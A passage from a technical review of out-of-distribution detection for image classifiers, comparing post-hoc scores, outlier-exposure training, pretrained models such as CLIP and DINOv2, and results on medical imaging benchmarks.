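- Average precision loss, which trains the network to rank images of a class above all others.

In tests by Genç and colleagues on CIFAR-10, triplet and average precision loss did slightly better than cross-entropy, by about 0.6 points on near-OOD and 1.3 on far-OOD. But on the 200-class ImageNet subset, cross-entropy had the best AUROC on both groups (83.5% and 91.2%). Triplet loss fell to 74.4% and 84.7%, and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, against 86.7% for cross-entropy. These differences can't be attributed to the loss alone, because each loss was paired with a score that suited it, such as nearest-neighbour distance for triplet loss and softmax-based scores for the others.

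### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD also has a public leaderboard, which opened in June 2023 and covers more than 35 methods and their combinations (described in *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, OpenOOD, 2023). Several of the newest scores are easier to compare in papers that test them side by side.

Kim and Yoon tuned all their scores on OpenOOD's validation sets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all outlier sets, both near and far. The ImageNet-1K figures are also averaged over a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a Swin-B.

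| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 90.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| ReAct | 89.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| SCALE | 86.6% | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| ViM | 90.1% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 66.9% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

Among the scores that other groups have tested, Mahalanobis++ comes closest to a good default. It scales the features to equal length, which improved the Mahalanobis score's results by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 on ImageNet-1K. Müller and Hein reported that it beat nearest neighbours in every case they considered, but nearest neighbours did one point better on CIFAR-10 in Kim and Yoon's test.

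Kim and Yoon's own score, MahaVar, improved on Mahalanobis++ by about a point. They tuned its one extra setting, the weight of the variance term, separately for each network. On the ResNet-50, MahaVar trailed SCALE and several newer activation-shaping and logit-scaling scores.

Even the scores with the best averages miss many outliers. On ImageNet-1K, MahaVar had an average FPR@95 of 44.7%, compared with 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 66.4% for MSP. MahaVar's rate ranged from 16.1% on iNaturalist's plants to 75.9% on SSB-hard, and was 59.0% on NINCO.

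*AdaSCALE* (2025), one of the newer activation-shaping scores, addresses a weakness in SCALE, which uses the same percentile cutoff for every input. AdaSCALE slightly alters some of an image's pixels and measures how much its largest activations change, since they tend to change more for outliers. An image with stable activations gets a higher percentile, so fewer activations exceed the cutoff and the scaling factor grows.

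In the earlier five-feature example, the ID input and the outlier each had two surviving features, and SCALE multiplied the ID input's features by 8.2 and the outlier's by 3.8. If the adaptive rule left one surviving feature for the ID input and three for the outlier, the factors would be 54.6 for the ID input and 3.2 for the outlier.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports that AdaSCALE averaged 85.7% over a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-T on ImageNet-1K, compared with 76.7% for SCALE. On CIFAR-10, AdaSCALE reached 86.6%, below the 89.8% of MSP. Adapting the percentile thus reduces the dependence on architecture, but activation shaping is still not a safe choice for every dataset.

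Pasarkar and Dieng's score, VNS, measures how much adding the new input increases the variety of a class's features. It sums these increases over the classifier's most probable classes, giving more weight to the more probable ones. VNS averaged 88.5% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 86.8% for a relative version of Mahalanobis++. Most of that lead seems to come from the weighting. When Pasarkar and Dieng applied the same weighting to the relative Mahalanobis++ score, its average rose to 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, VNS still led the weighted version by almost two points.

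In a car, speed may matter as much as a point of AUROC. On a ResNet-50, Pasarkar and Dieng measured 0.8 milliseconds per image for VNS, 2.5 for AdaSCALE and 64.7 for relative Mahalanobis++, including the time to run the network. Much of the time for relative Mahalanobis++ should be avoidable. All classes share one covariance matrix, so a program can transform an input's features once and then compute ordinary distances to the class means.

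### Why the newer figures do not form one ranking

Two papers tested nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 with OpenOOD's own ResNet-18s and got different results. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 78.4%, slightly below the MSP baseline, while Pasarkar and Dieng measured 81.7%, three points above it. MSP, which has no settings, scored about 78.6% in both papers. The difference may come from the choice of settings, since Kim and Yoon tuned their scores on OpenOOD's validation photographs and Pasarkar and Dieng used random noise.

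Confusion over FPR@95 also persists. For MSP on CIFAR-10, the two papers report nearly identical AUROCs but FPR@95 values of 51.3% and 37.0%. Kim and Yoon's 51.3% uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The 37.0% is probably a false-alarm rate instead, as in OpenOOD.

Other papers also change the test sets, as Hossain and colleagues did by counting covariate shifts as near-OOD. *DAVIS* (2026) and *Catalyst* (2026) compare their scores with AdaSCALE on a restricted set of outliers. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, *DAVIS* reports an error rate of 15.0% for its own score and 40.0% for AdaSCALE, but on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE did better by 4.5 points. Catalyst combined with ReAct was about equal to AdaSCALE on ImageNet (16.5% and 16.9%). The newest scores therefore show the same split between CIFAR and ImageNet as the 2024 results.

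### CLIP and DINOv2

The classifiers discussed so far were trained on images labelled with a fixed set of classes. CLIP was trained on a large collection of images paired with text. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The similarities serve as logits, so CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on those classes. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels or text, and needs at least a final layer trained on the known classes.

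Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP and DINOv2 with a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1K, using MSP and the maximum logit. Zero-shot CLIP did much better than the ImageNet-only transformer on far-OOD, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. DINOv2 with a trained final layer beat the ImageNet-only transformer on both near-OOD and far-OOD, and also classified more accurately. They caution that few existing scores work with zero-shot CLIP, so better ones might improve its results.

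Liang and colleagues later tested their LogitGap score on zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. Averaged over NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, LogitGap had an AUROC of 79.4% and an FPR@95 of 74.9%, compared with 77.2% and 78.8% for MSP. On NINCO alone, MSP's AUROC was 73.6% with CLIP but averaged 78.8% on the three ImageNet classifiers Kim and Yoon tested, so broad pretraining evidently does not guarantee better detection of difficult outliers.

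MSP on CLIP does much better with fewer known classes. Its average AUROC rose from 77.2% with 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID to 90.4% with 100, using the same three outlier sets. CoOp, which adjusts CLIP's class descriptions using a few labelled images, did worse than zero-shot CLIP on the 1,000-class test, averaging 74.8% with one image per class and 76.2% with four.

### What counts as unseen after pretraining

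The ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K never learned to recognise classes outside that dataset's list of 1,000, but a pretrained network may have. For example, CLIP's training data may include thousands of captioned photographs of northern elephant seals, one of NINCO's classes. These photographs still count as OOD because "northern elephant seal" is not on the list.

Zhang and colleagues propose defining OOD relative to a reference distribution, which for CLIP could be either the ImageNet-1K classes or all of its training data. The seal is an outlier relative to the ImageNet-1K classes, but probably not relative to the training data. Benchmarks use the class list, which makes sense for a system that must reject whatever falls outside its task. For example, a wildlife monitor with no class for seals should flag them however well its network can recognize them.

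But a good result on such a test may be weak evidence that a method can detect objects that were also absent from the pretraining data. OpenOOD addresses a similar problem for methods that train on sample outliers by requiring that the classes of those outliers not overlap with those of the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues warn that an overlap turns detection into ordinary supervised classification. They exempt CLIP and DINOv2 from the rule that a classifier should learn only from ID training images, because pretraining makes the rule impossible to follow.

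The overlap is easier to trace with ImageNet-21K than with CLIP's data. All 980 SSB-hard classes come from ImageNet-21K, which researchers often use for pretraining. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has therefore learned to recognise the classes that count as unknown in SSB-hard, even if it was later fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

It is hard to measure how much such overlap inflates results. Hossain and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes many plants. With this network, Mahalanobis++ reached 98.8% on iNaturalist's plants, compared with Kim and Yoon's average of 95.7% over their three networks. On textures it scored lower than their average, at 89.3% against 93.2%. Having seen plants in pretraining could explain this pattern, but the networks also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to pretrain the same network twice, with and without the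 outlier classes. For a model like CLIP, that would mean finding and removing every image of those classes from its training data, including images whose captions don't mention them.

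## Does training on sample outliers help?

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on its usual labelled images together with other images that it should be unsure about. This deliberately exposes the network to "unknown" classes, which pretraining can also do by accident. Outlier exposure can improve detection much more than switching to a better post-hoc score, but the gain depends heavily on which outliers the developers choose.

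### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich add a second term to the training loss:

L = E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the correct class y of an ID image x. The second term is averaged over the sample outliers x′ and is lowest when all K classes get the same probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.5 in the image experiments.

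In a three-class classifier, the target for an ID image of the first class is (1, 0, 0), and the target for an outlier is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The knee image in the first section had logits of 2, −2 and −3, which give probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Its outlier loss is 3.02, well above the minimum of log 3, or 1.10. The gradient of this loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/3, so training pushes the top logit down and the other two up. The OOD score can still be MSP, which is now more likely to be low for outliers.

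Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with this loss for ten epochs. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, with all CIFAR images removed. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning also helped on text, where the AUROC of a film-review classifier rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. The training outliers did not include the test sets. However, CIFAR comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the image outliers matched the ID images unusually well in style.

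### Energy margins, synthetic outliers and an extra class

The uniform target controls the differences between logits but not their level. The logits (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0) both satisfy it perfectly, although their energies are −6.1 and −1.1. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the energy directly, replacing the outlier term with

L_energy = E_ID[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

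The loss penalises ID images with an energy above m_in and outliers with an energy below m_out. If the margins are −10 and −4, an ID image with an energy of −8 adds 4 to the loss and an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 9. An outlier with an energy of −3 adds nothing because it is above m_out.

On CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 was 51.0% for MSP on the original network, 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 80.4%, 58.1% and 47.6%. The six test sets include the scaled-down scenes with resizing artefacts, but the gain on CIFAR-10 was also large for Places365, where the rate fell from 59.5% to 19.1% with outlier exposure and 9.0% with energy fine-tuning. Classification error on ordinary test images changed by at most about half a percentage point.

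Both methods need a collection of real outliers. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate artificial ones in feature space instead:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a shared covariance matrix, as for the Mahalanobis score.
2. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely, which lie at the edge of the class.
3. Pass these points through the last layer to get their logits and energies.
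4. Train the network to separate these energies from those of ID inputs.

Du and colleagues tested VOS on a network that locates and classifies everyday objects. The AUROC was 83.7% for the plain energy score, 88.7% for VOS and 90.2% for outlier exposure with real images. The gap between VOS and outlier exposure was much wider for CIFAR-10 classification. VOS had an average FPR@95 of 24.9%, compared with the 8.5% that Liu and colleagues measured for outlier exposure on the same six test sets.

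A fourth option is to give the classifier an extra "none of these" class. The target for an outlier in the three-class example becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and the probability of the fourth class is the OOD score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than the uniform target. When Du and colleagues tried it with their synthetic outliers, the AUROC fell from 88.7% to 85.3%.

### How the choice of outliers changes the result

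Hendrycks and colleagues first tried making outliers by adding noise to training images, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

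The variety of outliers also mattered. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers, 85.1% with thirty, and 85.3% with fifty. CIFAR-10's ten classes hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the 80 million worked almost as well as the larger samples.

Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that training outliers do not have to resemble later outliers. Their main example is a house-number classifier that became better at detecting emojis and letters after training on photographs of natural scenes as outliers. But MSP already detected the emojis and letters with an AUROC of at least 96% before the extra training, so the example is weak evidence about harder cases.

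Zhang and colleagues' tests for OpenOOD v1.5 suggest that resemblance matters a good deal. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet subset, near | ImageNet subset, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
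| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure gained eight points on near-OOD but less than four on far-OOD, where nearest neighbours did better without training on outliers (82.4%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Resemblance doesn't fully explain the method's gains, since it also gained more than five points on far-OOD on CIFAR-10. VOS barely differed from plain energy except on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets.

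Training on outliers doesn't guarantee improvement either. Three other methods that trained on the same outliers did worse than outlier exposure in every column, and two of them scored below MSP on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets.

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the classes of training and test outliers separate, because a network trained on bottles could otherwise score well just by recognising bottles. The first version let them overlap. For the CIFAR tests in v1.5, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. The resulting set, TIN-597, shares no class with the test outliers. But its images come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, so a network can learn the look that the two sets share without having seen any of the test classes. Zhang and colleagues left this comparison out for the full ImageNet-1K because they found it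 too hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

For the 200-class ImageNet subset, the training outliers were the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. They came from the same source as the ID images, so the network could not separate the two by style, and the near-OOD gain was only 1.5 points. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar set-up with 100 known classes and 800 outlier classes, in which outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8%. The paper's own variant reduced the error rate at the 95% threshold from 69.2% to 63.6%, but also lowered the AUROC to 80.8%.

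Li and colleagues tested an extra outlier class with very little variety. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, and then showed it the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. In practice, anyone would use far more than two kinds of outlier, and the AUPR results above suggest that a wider selection would have helped.

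An extra class did much better in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which tested an apple-leaf classifier with five categories (four diseases and healthy). The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs of objects outside ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROCs for three test sets and the average accuracy across the five categories.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
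| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra outlier class | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 58% for MSP on flowers, which would still leave a large gain.)

None of the three test sets supplied training outliers, so the extra class generalised well beyond its examples. This was probably easier than in Li and colleagues' experiment, because apple leaves form a narrow group and the network only had to learn how they differ from a broad range of other things. The test included no leaves from other crops and no unlisted apple diseases, which would be the hardest outliers for an orchard. The comparison between methods is also imperfect, because the network with the extra class used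 separate yes/no outputs, which alone improved detection greatly, and did not start from the fine-tuned leaf classifier.

### Costs to the classifier

Accuracy on ordinary test images usually changes little. In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure lowered it by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop under covariate shift. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and with TIN-597 as sample outliers, each with three random seeds. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST's handwritten digits. But on altered or newly collected images of the known classes, it reduced classification accuracy by over 10%.

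Li and colleagues' explanation is that the loss trains the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images, and that this uncertainty spreads to unusual images of known classes. Image style may also contribute. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers from another dataset tend to overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets. Two of the three test collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain shrunken ImageNet photographs, as TIN-597 does, so the network may have learned to be unsure about any image with that look. This would not explain the drop in performance on the third collection, which consists of CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

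A developer who uses outlier exposure should also measure accuracy on shifted images of the known classes. A hospital that checked accuracy only on images from its current scanner, for example, could miss a drop in accuracy until it bought a new scanner.

According to *AOE* (2026), the uniform target also shrinks the margins between classes too much and limits how far outliers can move away from ID inputs. A wolf looks more like a dog than a truck, yet in a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks, the uniform target assigns equal probability to all three classes. *AOE* replaces this target with a softened version of the network's own prediction. This helps less when the outliers have little in common with the known classes, because the softened predictions are then nearly uniform.

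Training with outliers can also fail. Shah found that a high learning rate combined with a large λ made the leaf classifier give nearly uniform predictions even for apple leaves. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that training from scratch with outliers can work better than fine-tuning. With Shah's roughly 10,000 leaf images, however, training from scratch did not converge reliably, while fine-tuning the existing classifier at a lower learning rate did.

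### When the likely outliers are known

Training on outliers makes the most sense when developers can predict what will go wrong and collect examples. For instance, a hospital that expects mislabelled knee and hand X-rays to reach its chest program already has thousands of such images in its archive. It helps here if the training outliers closely resemble the later ones, and the benchmark rule against shared classes does not apply to the finished system. Li and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of these methods, accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples share a structure and represent the outliers the system will meet. They doubt this is realistic for driving, where each unknown object may be different.

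Such a system still needs a test on kinds of outliers it has not trained on, because a good result on knee X-rays alone would show only that it recognises knees. The hospital could, for example, leave all hand X-rays out of training and check whether the program flags them.

Sometimes the likely outliers are known but rare. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Engineers can easily record healthy machines, but faults are infrequent, so a large and varied set of recordings of faults is hard to obtain.

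A deployed system also receives real outliers among its ordinary inputs. Shah tested WOODS, a method that learns from this unlabelled mixture. It trains the detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible while limiting both classification errors and false alarms on known ID images. With a roughly equal mixture of leaves and outliers, WOODS reached AUROCs of 76% to 87% on the three test sets, better than MSP but worse than outlier exposure. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.6%. WOODS was also the hardest method to train, and early settings caused a 20% drop in validation accuracy.

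## Do the results hold in medical imaging?

The rankings of detection scores on photographs do not hold for medical images, where several scores that perform best on ImageNet do little better than guessing. Detectors can usually reject the wrong kind of image, such as a knee X-ray given to a chest X-ray classifier, but they have been much less successful at detecting an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise ordinary scan.

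### Three kinds of medical outlier

The difficulty was already clear in 2020, when Cao and colleagues compared detectors on frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina (fundus images) and microscope slides of lymph nodes. They divided the outliers into three kinds:

- Unrelated images, such as handwritten digits or a wrist X-ray sent to a chest program.
- Wrongly prepared images, such as a blurred X-ray or one taken from the wrong side.
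- Correctly taken images of a condition that was absent from the training data.

Each detector was fitted with some outlier sets and tested on others of the same kind. For example, a detector fitted with X-rays of enlarged hearts was tested on X-rays showing nodules, masses and pneumothorax. The tests contained equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

On X-rays and fundus images, many methods adequately detected unrelated and wrongly prepared images. No method detected unseen conditions in chest X-rays significantly better than guessing across the repeated trials, whichever view the classifier used. Cao and colleagues lacked suitable data to run this test on the lymph-node slides.

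The most accurate detector on average was a simple classifier that learned to separate the features of ID images from those of sample outliers. Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well because they often fitted it with three outlier sets instead of one. Their ranking of detectors was almost the opposite of Shafaei and colleagues' ranking on natural photographs, although both teams used the same code for the methods they both tested.

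Later studies confirm that the first two kinds of outlier can be easy to detect. Karimi and colleagues trained a generative network on frontal chest X-rays and detected side views with 97.5% accuracy. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how photographs of the outer eye or chest X-rays can end up in a program for fundus images, and says these should be fairly easy to detect. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on 50 MRI images and 50 unrelated pictures, including photographs and X-rays. The paper says that harder cases, such as brain CT scans and corrupted MRI slices, still need to be tested. A hospital could use such a filter to catch mix-ups, but these results don't show that it would detect a disease missing from its training data.

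### OpenMIBOOD's results

OpenMIBOOD applies the design of OpenOOD to 14 medical datasets. Gutbrod and colleagues used it to test 24 post-hoc scores on three classifiers. The first sorts small crops from tumour slides by whether they show a dividing cell, a cell that only looks like it is dividing, or neither. The second recognises surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The third uses brain MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

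| Benchmark | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG (tumour slides) | Other scanners | Other tumour types, mostly also from other scanners | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR (surgery) | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 (brain MRI) | A different MRI setting or scanner | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans of the same people | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

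The next table gives near-OOD AUROCs for a selection of the scores, including MDSEns, the multi-layer Mahalanobis score.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
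| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| MDSEns | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Energy did no better than guessing, and ASH, the leader on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, did only slightly better. The error rates are worse than the AUROCs suggest. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images, a hospital using MSP would have to flag 91.7% of its ordinary images on average. The figure is 48.8% for ViM and 12.0% for MDSEns. (The paper's text defines this rate the other way round, but the individual values are exact fractions of the number of ID test images, so they must be false-alarm rates.)

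The ranking of the relative Mahalanobis distance also changed. Subtracting a background distance had raised the near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K by more than 21 points, but here it lowered the average by almost 15. This is probably because a new scanner shifts the features in directions that have little to do with the classes, which are the directions the subtraction cancels.

Distance-based scores generally did better than output-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and fall into fewer classes, which may keep their features closer together, but they leave the explanation to future research. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the MIDOG and PhaKIR images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. The section on causes of failure covers training on a single kind of image.

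In the surgical benchmark, the far-OOD sets were often harder to detect than the near-OOD sets. ViM's AUROC fell from 81.1% on other instruments to 55.3% on bowel polyps and eye surgery, and MSP's fell from 50.2% to 32.5%. An image from another branch of medicine can therefore receive a more in-distribution score than an image of an unknown instrument.

### What the multi-layer Mahalanobis score detects

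MDSEns is the only score in the medical comparison with consistently high near-OOD results, but it performs close to chance on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 49.7% in the OpenOOD v1.5 tests and 54.5% in tests by Gutbrod and colleagues. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its medical results may be misleading.

One reason for caution is that MDSEns uses labelled outliers to learn how much weight to give each layer. The fitting data combined samples from every near-OOD set in a benchmark, so MDSEns was fitted on examples of each type of outlier in the near-OOD test. The other scores used these samples only to choose a few settings, if at all.

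The MIDOG data also make it possible to separate a change of scanner from a change of tumour type, which usually occur together. Two sets show the same tumour type as the training data but come from other scanners. Two others show different tumour types but come from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data and have the same staining. In the remaining five, the tumour type changes along with the scanner or the staining. The table gives average AUROCs for the three groups.

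| What differs from the training data | MDSEns | Mahalanobis, last layer | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 99.2% | 58.6% | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Tumour type only | 72.6% | 58.1% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 55.5% |

MDSEns detects a new scanner almost perfectly, even though the fitting data included neither scanner-only set. When the scanner has already changed, an unfamiliar tumour adds almost nothing to the score. When only the tumour type changes, catching 95% of the outliers would mean flagging 84% to 87% of ordinary images. MDSEns is still the best of the four scores in that row, but it leads by only about 15 points, compared with at least 34 in the other two rows.

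Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to edges and colours and so to differences between scanners and stains. They also cite work on 3D scans in which simple comparisons of image brightness performed as well as scores from deeper layers. The fitting probably strengthened the effect. Five of the seven near-OOD sets in MIDOG differ in scanner or stain as well as tumour type, so layers that respond to those differences would have separated most of the examples.

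A benchmark can avoid this mixture by taking its near-OOD images from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) holds out some classes of a dataset as near-OOD and treats images from other datasets as far-OOD.

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much MDSEns depends on its outlier examples. When they fitted the layer weights with one outlier set at a time, the weights varied widely. Early layers dominated for some MIDOG sets, middle layers for some surgical sets and late layers for ImageNet-1K. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO, produced different weights.

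They then built PRISM, a general-purpose score that needs no outliers. PRISM scales the features from several depths of the network to length 1 and joins them into one vector. It finds the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most across the training data. The score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

Averaged over OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD and more distant outliers, PRISM reached an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 98.4% for MDSEns and 84.1% for Mahalanobis++, which uses only the last layer. A score that makes good use of earlier layers can therefore achieve most of the advantage of MDSEns on medical images without outlier examples. On ImageNet-1K, PRISM reached 90.0% and MDSEns 54.4%. The OpenMIBOOD averages do not show whether PRISM is any better at finding a new tumour type when the scanner stays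 the same.

### The confident grasper and the harmless smoke

In the surgical benchmark, outliers can receive higher confidence scores than ID images. One of its near-OOD sets, EndoSeg18, contains images of robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. The classifier labelled many of these instruments "Grasper", a class it had been trained on. Its average confidence in that label was 79.1% on ID images and 94.0% on the robotic instruments. An 85% confidence threshold would therefore reject a typical grasper and accept a typical robotic instrument.

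On this set, MSP had an AUROC of 34.6% and energy 14.4%. Energy therefore ranked the robotic instrument as more familiar than the in-distribution image in about six out of seven pairs, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking. Reversing the sign of the energy score would help here but would worsen its results on Cholec80, a set of other gallbladder surgery instruments, where energy had an AUROC of 60.8%.

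Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of most of the robotic instruments lay near the grasper class. They suspect that the classifier uses "Grasper" as a default for instruments that clearly belong nowhere else. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures plain distance between scaled features, also failed on the robotic instruments, with an AUROC of 40.9%. But the Mahalanobis score reached 94.8% with features from the same layer.

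The two distances probably disagree because the robotic instruments differ from graspers in directions where the training features hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions much more weight. The residual score, which measures only directions with little variation, reached 95.5% on the same images, which supports this explanation.

MSP had an AUROC of only 28.5% on pictures of bowel polyps because the classifier was more confident in its "No-Instrument" label on them than on ID images. That label is correct for nearly all of the polyp pictures, since only ten of the 1,000 contain an instrument, so the high confidence was not misplaced. A hospital might still want to reject the pictures because they show the wrong organ, so whether this result counts as a failure depends partly on the definition of OOD.

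Smoke raises a similar problem. Surgeons produce it when they seal tissue with heat, and OpenMIBOOD has separate sets for medium smoke, where the instrument is still easy to recognise, and heavy smoke, where it is not. On medium smoke, the AUROC was 23.7% for energy, 45.7% for MDSEns and 63.6% for ViM, the best of all 24 scores. On heavy smoke, MDSEns reached 84.4% and ViM 81.1%. (The paper's text praises the residual score on medium smoke and describes ViM as much weaker, but its detailed results show the opposite.)

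A map of the pixels that influenced one prediction showed that the classifier relied mostly on the region around the instrument, so smoke elsewhere may hardly affect the features. This would explain why the score couldn't separate smoky images from clear ones, which would give an AUROC near 50%. It doesn't explain an AUROC of 23.7%, which means that smoky images tend to be scored as more familiar than clear ones.

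The choice of videos may explain the rest. All 427 ID test images come from a single operation that was not in the training data. The smoky images come from five operations, four of which supplied the training images. A smoky image can therefore show the same patient and lighting as the training data, while a clear test image shows a new patient. This flaw affects every PhaKIR result to some degree, because an unusual test operation would make all outliers look more familiar by comparison.

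### Scores designed for medical images

*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP-like models trained on medical images and their descriptions. At several depths of the network, it compares an image with short descriptions of the known conditions. It keeps all the similarities instead of only the highest, and joins them to 32 numbers that summarise the image's features. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to unlabelled ID images.

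In the team's chest X-ray test, the ID images are normal or show pneumonia. The outliers cover three separate types of shift: chest X-rays with other findings, chest X-rays of children, and everyday photographs. The table gives AUROCs for two medical models, with two text descriptions of the known conditions. "Best text match" is the counterpart of MSP for such models.

| Model | Score | Other findings | Children | Photographs |
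|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | Best text match | 54.2% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| UniMedCLIP | Mahalanobis, image features only | 62.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| UniMedCLIP | CLASP | 66.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | Best text match | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | Mahalanobis, image features only | 53.2% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | CLASP | 57.3% | 96.0% | 100.0% |

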